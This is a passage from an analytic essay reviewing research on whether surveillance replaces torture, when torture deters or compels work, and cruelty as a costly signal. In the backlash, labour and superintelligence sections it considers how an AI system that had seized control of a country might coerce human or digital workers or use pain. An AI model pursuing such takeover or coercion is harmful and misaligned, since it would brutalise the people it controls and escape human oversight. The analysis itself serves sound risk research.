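The most detailed quantitative study, Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), concerns China. It starts from the problem that people who fear arrest hide their opinions, which makes it hard for a ruler to tell radicals from moderates. A ruler who can't tell them apart has to spend money on public services for everyone, which at least keeps the moderates from protesting. Arresting the radicals costs less, but the ruler has to be able to identify them.

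To test this, Xu used the Golden Shield Project, a police system that linked population databases to internet monitoring and to identity checks in hotels and stations. When a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. Counties received the system at different times, so Xu could use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in counties that had the system with the change over the same years in counties that did not.

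About 40 of China's prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts in their counties then rose 11.6% more than elsewhere. A more cautious model that controls for each county's spending in the previous year gives a difference of 3.6%. The spending data end in 2007, only two years after the change. Some of the money will also have gone on ordinary crime.

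The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. For this phase, Xu counted political prisoners, using 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017 from a US congressional commission's database. Pilot counties detained about 0.1 more activists a year than other counties. The average was 0.13, so the number of political prisoners almost doubled. The result holds when Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest, are excluded, although the conservative estimate falls to 0.04.

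By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and the rest had closed. The police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, or the dissidents may have learned to hide, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations. If the police had run out of people to arrest, surveillance would have been a complement for the first few years and closer to a substitute after that.

The same counties increased their welfare and agricultural spending more slowly than counties without the system. Surveillance is a painless alternative to inflicting suffering only when the agent does nothing painful with what it learns. In China, it seems to have made welfare, another painless alternative, less attractive by making arrests easier and better targeted.

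By contrast, *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment* (Steinert, 2023) argues that surveillance reduces political imprisonment. It uses county-level data from East Germany, which by one estimate had a spy for every 66 citizens. Steinert's explanation is that a government more certain of its targets detains people more selectively and moves towards quieter methods.

Both arguments may be right, because the effect of information depends on what an uninformed government would do. Better information should reduce arrests if the government would otherwise arrest large numbers of people to be safe, and increase them if it would otherwise hold back because it doesn't know whom to arrest. Xu cites a comparison of Bulgaria and Iraq in which the Bulgarian secret police moved from mass repression to surveillance and targeted repression as their information improved. China's county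 governments in 2005 were not making mass arrests, so the cameras had few mistaken arrests to prevent.

### Precision

Iraq under Saddam Hussein shows what a badly informed government may do. Blaydes (2018), in *State of Repression*, used documents that came out of the country after the 1991 uprisings and the 2003 US invasion to study why the regime relied on blunt punishments that seemed to work against its own interests. She argues that the regime often didn't know who had rebelled, so it punished the community the rebels came from. It did this most to the groups it knew least about. The three Kurdish provinces in the north were especially hard for Baghdad to monitor. Collective punishment strengthened people's attachment to the group that had suffered, so it could also strengthen the regime's opponents.

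A government can evidently collect a great deal of information and still lack the names it needs. According to Stanford News' *Ba’ath Party archives at the Hoover Institution reveal brutality* (2018), Iraq's ruling party kept records on people from high school to retirement, and Blaydes found more than 2,000 reports of rumours, including one about the price of tomatoes.

In *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) argues that a government that leaves the internet on can use it to collect intelligence on its opponents and aim its violence at particular people. Cutting the connection makes it harder for the opposition to organise, but the government loses that intelligence and kills more indiscriminately. Gohdes used machine learning to sort more than 60,000 records of killings by the Syrian state into targeted and untargeted, and compared them with internet access in each region over time. In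 an early version of the work, Gohdes (2014) estimated that about one killing in four was targeted where the internet was fully accessible, and that the share was lower where access was restricted. She told EFF, a digital rights organisation, that a higher proportion of people were also being arrested or tortured in places with access.

These results are about proportions, and the targeted share of killings can rise without any more people being killed. Suppose the state kills 100 people in a region without internet access and 40 in a region with access, and that it deliberately chose 10 of the victims in each. The targeted share is 10% in the first region and 25% in the second, but the number of targeted killings is the same. Shutdowns in Syria coincided with much more killing overall. CPH Tech Policy Brief, which summarises her later book, reports that nationwide internet disruptions are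 also associated with more state repression around the world.

The Syrian government chose where to cut the internet, and it may have done so where it was about to attack. Heavy fighting would then explain both the shutdown and the untargeted deaths, so we can't conclude that surveillance saved lives.

AI should make it easier to pick out individuals. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) notes that widely available language models can classify text, map social networks and identify names, all of which are part of surveillance systems that states already use. But even a good classifier struggles to pick out members of a very small group. Suppose a city of one million has 100 protest organisers, and a system flags 90 of them along with 1% of everyone else. It flags about 10,000 people who aren't organisers, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags is an organiser. A stricter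 setting might wrongly flag only 100 people but miss half of the organisers.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* calls this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argues that more data and better engineering won't remove it, because real threats are rare, citizens adapt, and officials have reasons to manipulate the figures. That seems right about the trade-off. However, a better predictor would still make fewer mistakes of both kinds, so a capable AI system could face the same dilemma and hurt far fewer people by mistake than any existing police force. The total number of people it hurt would also depend on how many it wanted to hurt.

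### Severity

The case that surveillance replaces torture is strongest if governments mostly torture and kill in response to open opposition, because a government that prevented protests would then have no protesters to torture. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) presents a game-theoretic model of preventive repression, in which technology helps the opposition to organise but also helps the state to stop it early. *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022), by the same political scientists in Political Violence at a Glance, explains that governments tend to use violent abuses to react to opposition and digital tools to prevent it. It gives the example of Egypt, where the government that followed the Arab Spring learned from its predecessor's failure to control the internet and had faced no comparable protest movement since.

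Frantz and colleagues tested this across the world's autocracies from 2001 to 2017. They built an index of digital repression from experts' ratings of six practices, including social media monitoring, censorship and internet shutdowns. They compared year-to-year changes in this index with changes in an index of torture and political killings by the government.

The data partly supported the substitution argument. More digital repression was associated with a 4 to 6 percent lower chance of a protest in a given year, against a baseline chance of 58%. But torture and killing rose in the years when digital repression rose, even when Frantz and colleagues adjusted for technical capacity and online activity or left out countries in civil war. They conclude that governments use digital tools to find people and then use violence against them. They cite Egypt, where at least 33 opposition figures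 were reportedly arrested after the government hacked dissidents' phones.

This is the best direct evidence against the idea that surveillance replaces torture, but it has a serious weakness in that only one of the six practices in the index is monitoring. Shutdowns and censorship give a government no new information, and in Syria the pattern of violence that accompanied shutdowns differed from the one that accompanied surveillance. The six ratings rise and fall together so closely that it would be hard to separate their effects. The positive result could therefore come partly from governments that were cutting the internet during a crackdown. The better-targeting explanation is also an inference, since neither index records whether the victims were the people the government was looking for.

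The violence index doesn't isolate severity either, because it combines torture with killing and a country can score worse if more people suffer or if each suffers more. Judging severity alone requires evidence from particular prisons. *The Political Penal System in the Honecker Era*, a history of East German prisons between 1970 and 1989, found that guards assaulted prisoners less often than in the 1950s and that the authorities more often tolerated contact with families. The secret police had many informers inside the prisons by then, so the timing is consistent with surveillance replacing torture. But the state also cared about public opinion in the West, and from 1963 it released an average of 1,200 political prisoners a year for ransom. Either could explain the milder treatment even if surveillance played no part.

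The Iraqi archive contains a case in which information made no difference. In the mid-1990s Saddam Hussein ordered the mutilation of army deserters. Blaydes found a document that listed the number of deserters caught and the number punished, and a complaint in a later memo that doctors were not carrying out the punishment often enough. The government already had these men in custody and knew what they had done. It also often punished the families of people who failed to support the party, and it knew whose families they were.

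### What comparisons across countries can't show

When violence and digital repression rise together, fear of an uprising may be causing both. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* finds that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. A government that buys cameras in response to protests may also beat the protesters, and it might have beaten them without the cameras. Frantz and colleagues checked whether violence led to later digital repression and found no sign of it. That helps, but the government may still have been responding to a threat that it expected and the researchers didn't measure.

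National averages also don't show who was tortured, so even if torture rises after a government buys spyware, the victims may not be the people it spied on. Data on violence are also less reliable if surveillance makes repression harder to see. Xu points out that governments have an incentive to keep repression quiet so that citizens go on revealing their opinions. A fall in recorded violence could therefore mean that the police have become less violent, or that they have replaced public beatings with forms of repression that human rights organisations can't count.

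The Chinese study avoids many of these problems because it compares counties under one national government, and the ministry seems to have spread the pilot counties fairly evenly across the provinces. It can't measure torture, though, because detention records don't show how the police treated prisoners. The evidence is strongest on the number of detentions and weakest on severity, which matters most for the argument that a capable agent wouldn't need cruelty.

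### Which reasons for torture remain

Surveillance most clearly weakens the case for collective punishment when a government punishes a group because it doesn't know who is guilty. A government that knows who planted a bomb has less reason to punish the whole village. It may still want to punish the village to warn others, and Iraq's treatment of families suggests that some governments do.

Better surveillance can make torture in interrogation either less or more useful. An agent that can read a suspect's messages doesn't need to torture him for their contents. But surveillance also makes it more likely that the people an agent arrests know something nobody has written down, and in the interrogation model this can make torture worthwhile where it wasn't before. At the ratio estimated for Algiers, fifteen innocent people to one insurgent, a torturer whose loss from torture is half the victim's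 does best not to torture anyone. At one to one, the same torturer would gain from torture if it could commit to its threats, so better targeting would have led it to torture some people instead of none.

An agent with better surveillance would still have most of its reasons to use torture for punishment and intimidation, and surveillance may help with both by showing who disobeyed. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) describes cameras clustered where opposition parties organise and argues that people who know they are being watched often don't act at all. This would intimidate people without much violence, but surveillance alone may not work for long. Chen and Zhan's *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* argues from Chinese evidence that monitoring makes people follow rules without direct coercion, but that the effect fades as they get used to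 it and reassess the risk of disobeying. A government might then need to punish someone occasionally to keep people afraid of the cameras. States can also coerce exiles more easily than before. ECNL (2026), a European centre for non-profit law, describes how they use spyware and online harassment to do this without sending security forces abroad.

Whether better surveillance replaces torture depends largely on what else the agent can do with its information. The Chinese police system stops petitioners on their way to Beijing, which requires officers and perhaps a cell. An agent that also controlled the railway could refuse to sell them tickets. Venezuela's government used a list of several million voters who had tried to remove its president, and, according to research that Xu cites, the people on it lost about 5% of their earnings. This was a real harm, but much less severe than torture.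 An AI system with control over payments, transport and communications would have many easy ways to stop people from acting, and each would reduce its need to hurt them for that purpose. But refusing someone a ticket might not be enough if the agent wanted his treatment to frighten others.

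## Testing whether suffering would deter opposition or compel work

The limits on interrogation may not apply to deterrence or forced labour, because neither depends on getting a true answer out of the right prisoner. A government that tortures a man to frighten his neighbours needs them to hear about it and stay at home. An employer who beats a slow worker wants effort, which he can judge roughly by what the worker produces.

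### Why intimidation escapes the limits on interrogation

In 1999 Wantchekon and Healy, whose model Koppl criticised, described torture as a game between a state, a torturer and a victim. The torturer may be a sadist or "sensitive", and the victim may be weak or able to resist, but neither knows which the other is. When the state wants information, even a sensitive torturer might use some force to find out whether the victim will resist, and even a weak victim might hold out briefly to find out whether the torturer is a sadist. Torture can therefore happen when both people would like it to stop, although the sensitive torturer has reason to stop sooner than the sadist.

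When the state wants to intimidate its opponents, every type of torturer acts as a sadist would. No answer from the prisoner would complete the task, so the sensitive torturer no longer has a natural point to stop. Wantchekon and Healy conclude that torture becomes more widespread and crueller. They also argue that the only effective remedy is a culture of individual resistance. That remedy makes sense against interrogators who want information, but torturing a prisoner who says nothing can still frighten others.

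In the interrogation model, torture is limited mainly because the torturer gives up on a prisoner who stays silent, since that prisoner is probably the wrong person. Torturing the wrong person may intimidate others just as well. A government can also make its threats believable more easily than an interrogator can. Nobody sees whether an interrogator keeps his word in a closed cell, but a government that punishes its opponents year after year gains a reputation for doing so, and sparing one opponent would weaken the threat against the rest.

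Intimidation does require people to believe that obedience will spare them. Suppose someone would gain b by opposing the government, and torture would cost him D. He puts his risk of torture at p if he opposes the government and at q if he obeys. Fear keeps him obedient only if

*(p − q) × D > b.*

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 1,000 oppose the government. If the police torture 100 opponents and no one else, an opponent's risk is 10% and an obedient person's risk is zero. With D = 50 and b = 4, an opponent's expected harm is 5, which exceeds b and is enough to deter him. If the police instead torture 1,000 people at random, about 100 will be opponents, so everyone's risk is 10% and obedience doesn't reduce it. The police torture ten times as many people but deter no one. Harsher torture wouldn't help, because opponents and obedient people would still face the same risk.

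These risks are the ones people believe in, and their beliefs may be wrong. If the townspeople think that all the victims were rebels, the police can torture innocent people without weakening the threat, and a false confession may help them to do it. But if the neighbours know that a victim was innocent, they learn that staying at home is no protection. If the rebels can also hide their members, q may exceed p, and then torture gives people a reason to join them. (The same inequality applies to threats between AI systems, which might be able to check the risks much more exactly.)

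### What leads governments to torture more

If governments use torture to get information or to deter opponents, we would expect them to use it more when they face a threat. Early evidence for this was weak. *Transnational Terror and Human Rights* (Piazza and Walsh, 2009) found that repeated terrorist attacks led governments to commit more killings and disappearances, but had no discernible effect on torture.

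Conrad, Conrad and colleagues argue in *Who Tortures the Terrorists?* that this null result came from treating the state as a single actor. Armies, police forces and prisons have different jobs, so a foreign attack might change what soldiers do without changing what prison guards do. They used a dataset that codes Amnesty International's allegations by the agency responsible, for 135 countries from 1995 to 2005. It rates each country's military each year on a six-category scale from no torture to systemic torture. About 77% of the observations fall in the lowest category and 8% in the highest.

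Each transnational attack, in which the attackers and victims had different nationalities, raised the odds of a higher category in the following year by about 10%. An increase from 0 to 20 such attacks raised the predicted probability of systemic military torture from 2.8% to 23.6%. The size of this increase is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 43 percentage points. Twenty domestic attacks raised the probability by less than one percentage point. Neither kind of terrorism had a significant effect on torture by the police.

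In the same models, the odds of a higher category of military torture were about three times as high after a year with domestic unrest, which included riots, strikes, demonstrations and guerrilla warfare. Unrest was also associated with more torture by the police. The measure combines peaceful and violent opposition, so it can't show which of them governments react to.

Conrad and colleagues cite work by Davenport, Moore and Armstrong, who found that democracies are likely to torture when they face a threat, although they otherwise commit fewer gross abuses. Conrad and colleagues also found that transnational attacks had the largest effect on systemic military torture in the most democratic countries and no significant effect in the most autocratic ones. They suggest that voters object less when the victims are foreigners and that civilian leaders give the military more freedom in a crisis.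 People who have the power to penalise torture may therefore not want to use it.

It isn't clear which motive the pattern reflects. An army that knows little about a foreign group may want information, or it may just as easily want to punish the group's supporters. Torture might also provoke attacks, so the causation could run the other way. And Amnesty may look harder at an army after a large attack, which would produce more allegations even if the army's behaviour stayed the same.

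### Whether torture reduces violence

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Guatemala, where the army fought an insurgency and tortured people with little fear of punishment. Sullivan (2014), in *The (in)effectiveness of torture for combating insurgency*, used monthly data on political violence in each municipality from 1977 to 1994, compiled from 22 press and NGO sources and thousands of interviews. The study matched places and months with torture to similar ones without it, then compared how killings changed afterwards.

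Torture had no robust association with later killings by insurgents, but killings by government forces rose significantly. In a blog post about the study, Sullivan (2014) suggests that the insurgents adapted their organisation or won popular support, while the army's methods changed much less. He argues that if torture doesn't reduce insurgent violence, it hardly matters whether it produced information.

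This is a good argument against the usual justification for torture in a civil war. Torture had few drawbacks for the army, yet the army seems to have gained nothing from it, at least in reducing killings by insurgents, the outcome it should have cared about most. But the study looks at short-term changes in killings, and torture might have kept peasants from feeding the insurgents, or stopped trade unions from organising, without affecting how many people the insurgents killed that month. The army might also have tortured people where it expected attacks, and matching corrects for this only if the data include what the army knew.

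Killings by the army may have risen because soldiers killed people whom prisoners had named under torture. If the names were accurate, torture would have helped the army find people without making the insurgency any less violent. Alternatively, the army may have decided to attack a town and used both torture and killing in the same campaign.

Comparisons across countries point towards backlash, in which repression increases the opposition it is meant to stop. In *Why Respecting Physical Integrity Rights Reduces Terrorism*, Walsh and Piazza (2010) compared counts of terrorist attacks with an index that scores each government from 0 to 8 on torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment, with 8 meaning full respect for people's rights. The counts covered domestic attacks from 1998 to 2004 and transnational attacks from 1981 to 2003. A one-point improvement from the worst score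 was associated with 17% to 40% fewer attacks, depending on how attacks were counted. Further improvements were associated with smaller reductions.

Attacks can also cause repression, which would produce the same correlation. Walsh and Piazza tried dozens of variables but found none that could separate the two directions of causation. Instead, they measured repression a year before the attacks and cited their earlier finding that terrorism has little effect on repression. That finding eases the concern about torture and political imprisonment, but less so about killings and disappearances, which make up the other half of the index and did rise after repeated attacks.

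When Piazza and Walsh analyzed the index's four parts separately in *Physical Integrity Rights and Terrorism*, they found that governments that refrained from killings, disappearances and political imprisonment had significantly fewer attacks, but torture had no significant association with terrorism. Improving from the worst score was associated with 5.1 fewer attacks for political imprisonment, 4.5 for killings, 1.9 for torture and 1.3 for disappearances. They suggest that imprisonment and killings are harder to hide and so make better propaganda for the government's enemies.

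Part of the difference could come from how the data measure torture. The scale has three values, and the worst one covers every country with more than 50 allegations in a year, so 51 allegations and 51,000 get the same score. If most of the variation that matters is above 50, the analysis could easily miss a real effect.

The studies don't all agree. Conrad and colleagues report that a 2009 study by Regan found that torture reduces terrorist attacks. Overall, these results give little reason to think that torture is a reliable deterrent, but they don't show that it never deters anyone, because a government whose threats work may have few recorded victims.

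### Why backlash varies

The deterrence inequality explains part of the variation. START (2012), a consortium of terrorism researchers, reviews work by Young, who found that indiscriminate force can make more people willing to join an insurgency, while selective violence can be effective against violent groups. Walsh and Piazza argue that random violence turns people against the government especially when an organised group can promise to hit back. A villager who hates the army may stay at home unless there is a strong rebel force nearby to join.

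The rest depends largely on how much the government needs other people. Walsh and Piazza describe three ways in which abuse weakens a campaign against terrorism. First, the population stops giving information to the police and starts helping the terrorists. Second, political rivals use the abuses to attack the government, as happened in France when journalists and intellectuals publicised torture in Algeria. France had five governments between 1956 and 1958, and its counterterrorism policy became increasingly inconsistent. Third, foreign governments become reluctant to cooperate. After the CIA abducted suspects and sent them abroad for torture, courts in Germany and Italy issued arrest warrants for some of its staff.

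An AI system might not face all these problems. One that helped a government would still depend on that government's voters and allies, so backlash could harm it as much as it would harm a police force. But an AI system that had taken control of a country would have no rival parties and perhaps no allies to lose. If it also had excellent surveillance, it would not need informants, and it could punish opponents without harming bystanders. The human record of backlash gives little reason to expect torture to fail for such a system.

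However, a system with that much control could often block people's actions, as with the refused train ticket, and would then have little need to deter them. Deterrence is most useful to an agent that can punish people after they act but can't stop them from acting. Many governments are in this position, and an AI system might be in it for a while, for example if it controlled weapons and cameras but still relied on people to run its power stations. It would then need people to work as well as refrain from sabotage.

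### Pain as a way to make people work

Chwe (1990), in *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, models an employer and a worker to show that threatening pain can be rational, and that the pain falls on people with bad alternatives. Chwe uses the model to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat child workers but not adults.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) extends this approach by letting the employer make the worker's alternatives worse. In the model, the employer first chooses a level of coercion g, which could stand for guards, confiscated identity papers or a local court that favors him. He then offers a contract that sets a wage and a punishment for each outcome, success or failure. A worker who refuses the contract takes her outside option, such as a job in the city, which is worth ū, but she suffers g in leaving, so refusing is worth only ū − g to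 her.

If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work. Her effort a is the probability that the project succeeds, and it reduces her utility by c(a), which rises faster and faster as a approaches 1. The employer sees whether the project succeeded but can't see her effort. Under the best contract for him, he pays her only after success and, in almost all cases, punishes her after failure. The model assumes that building up the means of coercion has a cost for him but punishing her does not.

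One more unit of coercion makes escape less attractive, so the employer can cut the success wage by one unit and she will still accept. He pays that wage with probability a, so he saves a on average. He therefore adds coercion until

*cost of one more unit of coercion = a.*

In this model, an employer who wants more effort uses more coercion, because he pays the wage more often and so saves more by using coercion to reduce it. He uses less coercion when workers have better outside options. Those options make effort more expensive to buy, so he settles for less of it, pays the wage less often and gains less from coercion.

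In a worked example with invented numbers, success is worth 100 to the employer, effort a costs the worker −10 × ln(1 − a), and coercion g costs the employer 0.025g².

| Outside option | Coercion g | Chance of success | Wage after success | Punishment after failure | Worker's net payoff | Employer's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, coercion banned | 0 | 84% | 48 | 14 | 20 | 43 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 87% | 33 | 44 | 3 | 51 |
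| 40 | 16.6 | 83% | 51 | 8 | 23 | 34 |

(Punishment doesn't vanish when coercion is banned, because in the model a free worker will accept a penalty for failure if the wage is high enough to make up for it.)

When the worker's outside option is 20, coercion raises the employer's payoff by about 7 and lowers the worker's by about 17. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that coercion always reduces the combined welfare of employer and worker. It can still benefit the employer, and it does make people work harder. Doubling the outside option reduces coercion only slightly, but it cuts the punishment for failure from 44 to 8.

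In this example, the employer punishes only workers who worked as hard as he asked. Projects fail 13% of the time even with that effort, and he has to punish those failures because workers would otherwise have less reason to try. Similarly, the interrogator with a binding plan hurts only people who have nothing to tell him.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that an employer who could observe effort perfectly would never need to carry out a punishment. But he would still threaten the worker to keep her wage down. Their equations imply that he would use more coercion, because each unit of *g* would save him a full unit of pay instead of *a* units. In the example, coercion would rise from 17.4 to 20 and the worker's net payoff would fall to zero.

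### Who is most exposed

Outside options also matter in less formal accounts. Blattman (2010) argues in *The economics of child soldiering* that armed groups can't easily coerce able people, because they know they have good alternatives and run away. In his account, groups can trick or threaten only people with low ability into fighting, which helps explain why some groups recruit children.

Across a whole economy, scarce labour can encourage or discourage coercion. It raises the price of what workers produce, which encourages coercion by making their effort more valuable. It can also raise wages elsewhere, which discourages coercion by giving workers somewhere to go. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use these two effects to explain why serfdom declined in western Europe after the Black Death killed much of the population, while forced labour increased in eastern Europe when its population fell. They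 argue that the fall in the east probably raised grain prices more than it improved peasants' alternatives.

Coercion is also a poor way to get skilled work. In an extension of the model, employers use more coercion on workers who are more productive in their current jobs, so workers avoid learning skills that are useful only there and prefer skills that would help them after an escape. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this is why coercion is common in work that requires effort but little skill, and rarer in work that requires care.

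An AI system that needed human labour for a time could fit this model quite well. It would do better to pay engineers who could work for someone else. But if it controlled every employer and the food supply, the engineers would have no outside option, and threats might be cheaper than wages. It would still have trouble getting them to solve problems it couldn't solve itself, because an engineer who hates her employer can do a mediocre job without anyone being able to prove it.

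A digital worker would be in a worse position. A mind that runs on its employer's hardware can't run away, and the employer can set its outside option, which is what happens to it if it refuses, at almost no cost. If such a mind could suffer and its goals differed from its employer's, the model would predict heavy coercion.

### Would a superintelligence build workers that feel pain?

Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argued in 2017 that a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) might itself build minds that can suffer. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence might therefore make its worker robots or software agents able to feel pain, if that were the most efficient way to get the behaviour it wanted. If it had no empathy and no reason to avoid causing suffering, it could create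 vast numbers of such workers.

The obvious reply is that a designer who can edit a worker's motives doesn't need to hurt the worker. Employers use wages and threats because they can't directly change what people want. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the conflict comes from c(a), the cost of effort to the worker, and from her wish to be elsewhere. If the designer sets the cost of effort to zero and makes the worker want the project to succeed, she works as hard as she can without pay or punishment, and threats would use resources without making her work harder.

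This reply is convincing about *coercion* if the designer can edit motives, but it might not be able to. Today's developers shape AI systems largely through training, and can't directly write in the goals they want. A superintelligence would presumably be better at this, but it might acquire minds it hadn't designed, such as detailed copies of human brains, and find it easier to run them unchanged than to work out how to edit them. Like an ordinary employer, it would then have to motivate workers whose goals it hadn't chosen, but these workers couldn't leave.

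A painful design is unlikely to last long merely because replacing it takes resources. Suppose that redesigning a worker takes 1 million units of resources once, and that each redesigned copy saves 1 unit a year in supervision. With a thousand copies, recovering the initial outlay takes a thousand years. With a billion copies, it takes less than nine hours. The large populations that make this scenario so alarming therefore also strengthen the case for replacing pain with something better. But if the painful design were even 1% more productive, that gain would also multiply across copies, and a designer indifferent to suffering would choose pain.

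The reply is also weaker when pain is useful for learning, because even a well-motivated worker needs a strong signal when something goes wrong. A robot that wants to do its job still needs to notice that its arm is overheating and avoid the cause in future. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, even though they want to stay healthy.

The signal may not have to hurt. A thermostat responds to heat without suffering, as far as anyone can tell, and a more capable machine might respond to damage the same way. Evolution produced pain, but it could only modify existing animals, so this is limited evidence about what a designer with more freedom would choose. But nobody knows what makes a signal painful. If any signal strong enough to override a complex mind's other goals and hold its attention is also unpleasant, a designer couldn't build such a signal without causing suffering.

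In that case, the superintelligence would be closer to being indifferent to suffering than to having an instrumental reason to inflict it. It would lose nothing if its workers had no feelings, as long as they learned equally well. It would have an instrumental reason only if the feeling itself contributed to learning, so that a worker with the same wiring but no experience would learn less. Philosophers disagree about whether such a worker is possible.

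## Cruelty as a signal, and reasons to hide it

Deterrence depends on what people believe a ruler will do to them, and a ruler who has just taken power may have no record for them to judge by. Announcing that he will do anything to stay in office won't convince them, because a ruler who plans to flee at the first riot would say the same. He needs a costly signal, which is an act that reveals something about a person because someone who was only pretending would lose too much by doing it. Cruelty might reveal that a ruler is determined, that a gang punishes people who cheat it, or that a new recruit is loyal. The agent then gains from what other people learn, even if the victim has no information to give and does no work.

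### Why heavy torturers might sign a treaty against torture

Authoritarian governments that torture heavily have been more likely to sign the Convention against Torture than those that torture less. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, explain signing as a signal to the opposition, which doesn't know how much the ruler values office. In their model, signing puts him at risk only if he loses power, because courts rarely charge a sitting leader, but countries that have joined the convention must try or extradite a former one they find on their territory. A ruler who will torture as much as it takes expects to stay in power, so he risks little by signing, while a less determined ruler is more likely to end up in exile and face prosecution.

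Suppose a fallen ruler would lose 10 if prosecuted, and that a determined ruler has a 10% chance of falling while a half-hearted one has a 40% chance. Signing then carries an expected loss of 1 for the determined ruler and 4 for the half-hearted one. If being thought determined is worth 2, only the determined ruler signs, and his opponents can infer that they will probably lose. Signing distinguishes the two rulers only when the penalty is moderate. If prosecution meant a loss of 4, the expected losses would be 0.4 and 1.6, both rulers would sign, and opponents would learn nothing. If it meant a loss of 30, neither would sign.

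Hollyer and Rosendorff tested the theory on 129 authoritarian regimes between 1985 and 1996. Before they signed, signatories were about 15 percentage points more likely than other regimes to have the worst score on a three-point torture scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Signatories' risk of losing power at any given time was roughly half that of similar regimes. Deaths in civil wars fell after governments signed, but very few of the countries were fighting a civil war at the time. Of 28 estimates for strikes, riots and other unrest, 23 showed less unrest after signing, but only two were statistically significant.

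The result on survival is the strongest, but it isn't really a test of signalling. Determined rulers would stay in power longer even if none of their opponents had heard of the treaty. Hollyer and Rosendorff acknowledge that their estimates aren't causal and can't separate the effect of a ruler's determination from the effect of what opponents learn. Their best example of the danger the treaty poses to rulers is the attempt to extradite Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, from Britain in 1998. That was two years after their data end, so the rulers they studied would have had to foresee the danger without his example.

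The political scientist James Vreeland has a simpler explanation for why governments that torture sign human rights treaties. Where a dictator allows opposition parties, activists have enough freedom to go further than the government will tolerate, and it tortures some of them. The same parties press the government to sign the treaties. Opposition parties would then cause both the torture and the signing, and when Vreeland accounts for them, the link between the two is no longer statistically significant. Hollyer and Rosendorff reply that the link loses significance only when he also adds many other variables, and that its estimated size hardly changes. They also ask why an opposition would push for a treaty that didn't restrain anyone. That is a fair question, but their own explanation requires opposition activists to take a promise not to torture as a sign that the government will torture,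 and it is unclear how many would.

### Pirates and captives who hid their money

A gang that robs many victims can profit later from how it treats one of them, because that treatment builds its reputation. Leeson (2010), in *Pirational choice*, applies this to Atlantic and Caribbean pirates, mostly between 1716 and 1726. Once pirates had boarded a ship, they had to find the valuables, which captives could hide or drop into the sea. Torture might make a captive reveal hidden money at once, but if he had thrown it overboard, torturing him recovered nothing and took time that the pirates could have spent chasing another ship. They could profit from torturing him only if it persuaded future captives to hand everything over.

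As with the intimidation of dissidents, people who cooperated had to be safe. Leeson finds that pirates generally spared them and sometimes gave them presents. Pirates also released captives who could tell others what had happened. The *Boston News-Letter* reported that pirates had abused a captain for hiding his money and that they had been civil to crews who gave no trouble.

The black flag showed victims that their attackers were pirates. Spanish coast guards also attacked merchant ships in the Caribbean, but they were not supposed to massacre a crew that resisted. One crew told its captain that they would fight Spaniards but not pirates, so pirates gained from being recognised. They risked nothing extra by flying the flag, because they would hang anyway if caught. A coast guard that flew it gave up its legal protection and could hang too. But colonial governors had few ships to enforce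 this, and some coast guards raised a black flag against weak ships and produced their government papers when they met a strong one. This made the flag less reliable, although most merchant crews still surrendered to pirates without a fight.

Pirates also behaved like madmen in front of their captives, smashing cargo and burning ships. Leeson points out that they often had no room for the goods or nobody to sell them to. Captives who didn't know that could easily have overestimated how much the destruction cost the pirates.

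*Capitalists of the Caribbean*, a review in Commonplace of Leeson's book on pirates, objects that he reads the sources with his conclusion already in mind and relies heavily on a few published ones. Leeson himself calls his account conjectural, since pirates rarely explained themselves. In one of his cases, a merchant captain dropped 11,000 gold coins into the sea, and the pirate Edward Low tortured him and then killed the whole crew of 32. Leeson treats this as the kind of punishment that builds a useful reputation, but rage explains it at least as well. Most of the crew had presumably thrown nothing away, and killing them would have taught future crews that cooperating might not save them.

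### Violence that binds forced recruits

Cruelty can also be a signal among the people who commit it. Cohen (2013), in *Explaining Rape during Civil War*, examines why some armed groups commit rape on a massive scale and others never do. Using data on civil wars between 1980 and 2009, she finds that rape on this scale is associated with forced recruitment, through abduction or press-ganging. She argues that forced recruits begin as frightened strangers with no reason to trust each other, and that gang rape creates loyalty among them.

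Cohen also interviewed hundreds of people in Sierra Leone, Timor-Leste and El Salvador, many of them former fighters. According to Wilson Quarterly's *What Makes Rape More Common in Some Wars Than Others*, fighters in Sierra Leone said commanders rarely ordered rape. Many members of the main rebel force had joined as strangers, yet after the war they were more likely than veterans of a rival militia to keep in touch with the friends they had made. A survey found that women took part in about a quarter of the gang rapes there, which is hard to explain if the motive was sexual opportunity.

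In Wood, Blair and colleagues (2018), *Roundtable 10-20*, two reviewers of Cohen's book object that her theory explains why a group would commit violence together but not why the violence would be sexual. Cohen replies that rape binds people partly because it is risky for the perpetrators, and that the fighters knew a lot about the diseases they could catch. Another reviewer suggests that strong norms of gender inequality may cause both forced recruitment and rape. Cohen answers that armed groups in the same war, and so in the same society, often differ sharply in how much they rape. El Salvador is an exception to the theory, because both sides sometimes recruited by force but committed little rape. Cohen attributes this to pressure from the United States on the army and to severe penalties among the rebels. Rwanda is another exception, because commanders there very likely ordered the rape.

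This violence is a doubtful signal of loyalty. A recruit who expects his comrades to hurt him for refusing will take part whether or not he is loyal, so they learn little about his loyalty. The violence may instead bind him to the group by changing his options. Wood and colleagues describe how it cuts recruits off from their communities, and a man who can't go home has more reason to stay. A commander could benefit from this without having planned it, and Cohen thinks the fighters' goal of creating bonds is probably subconscious.

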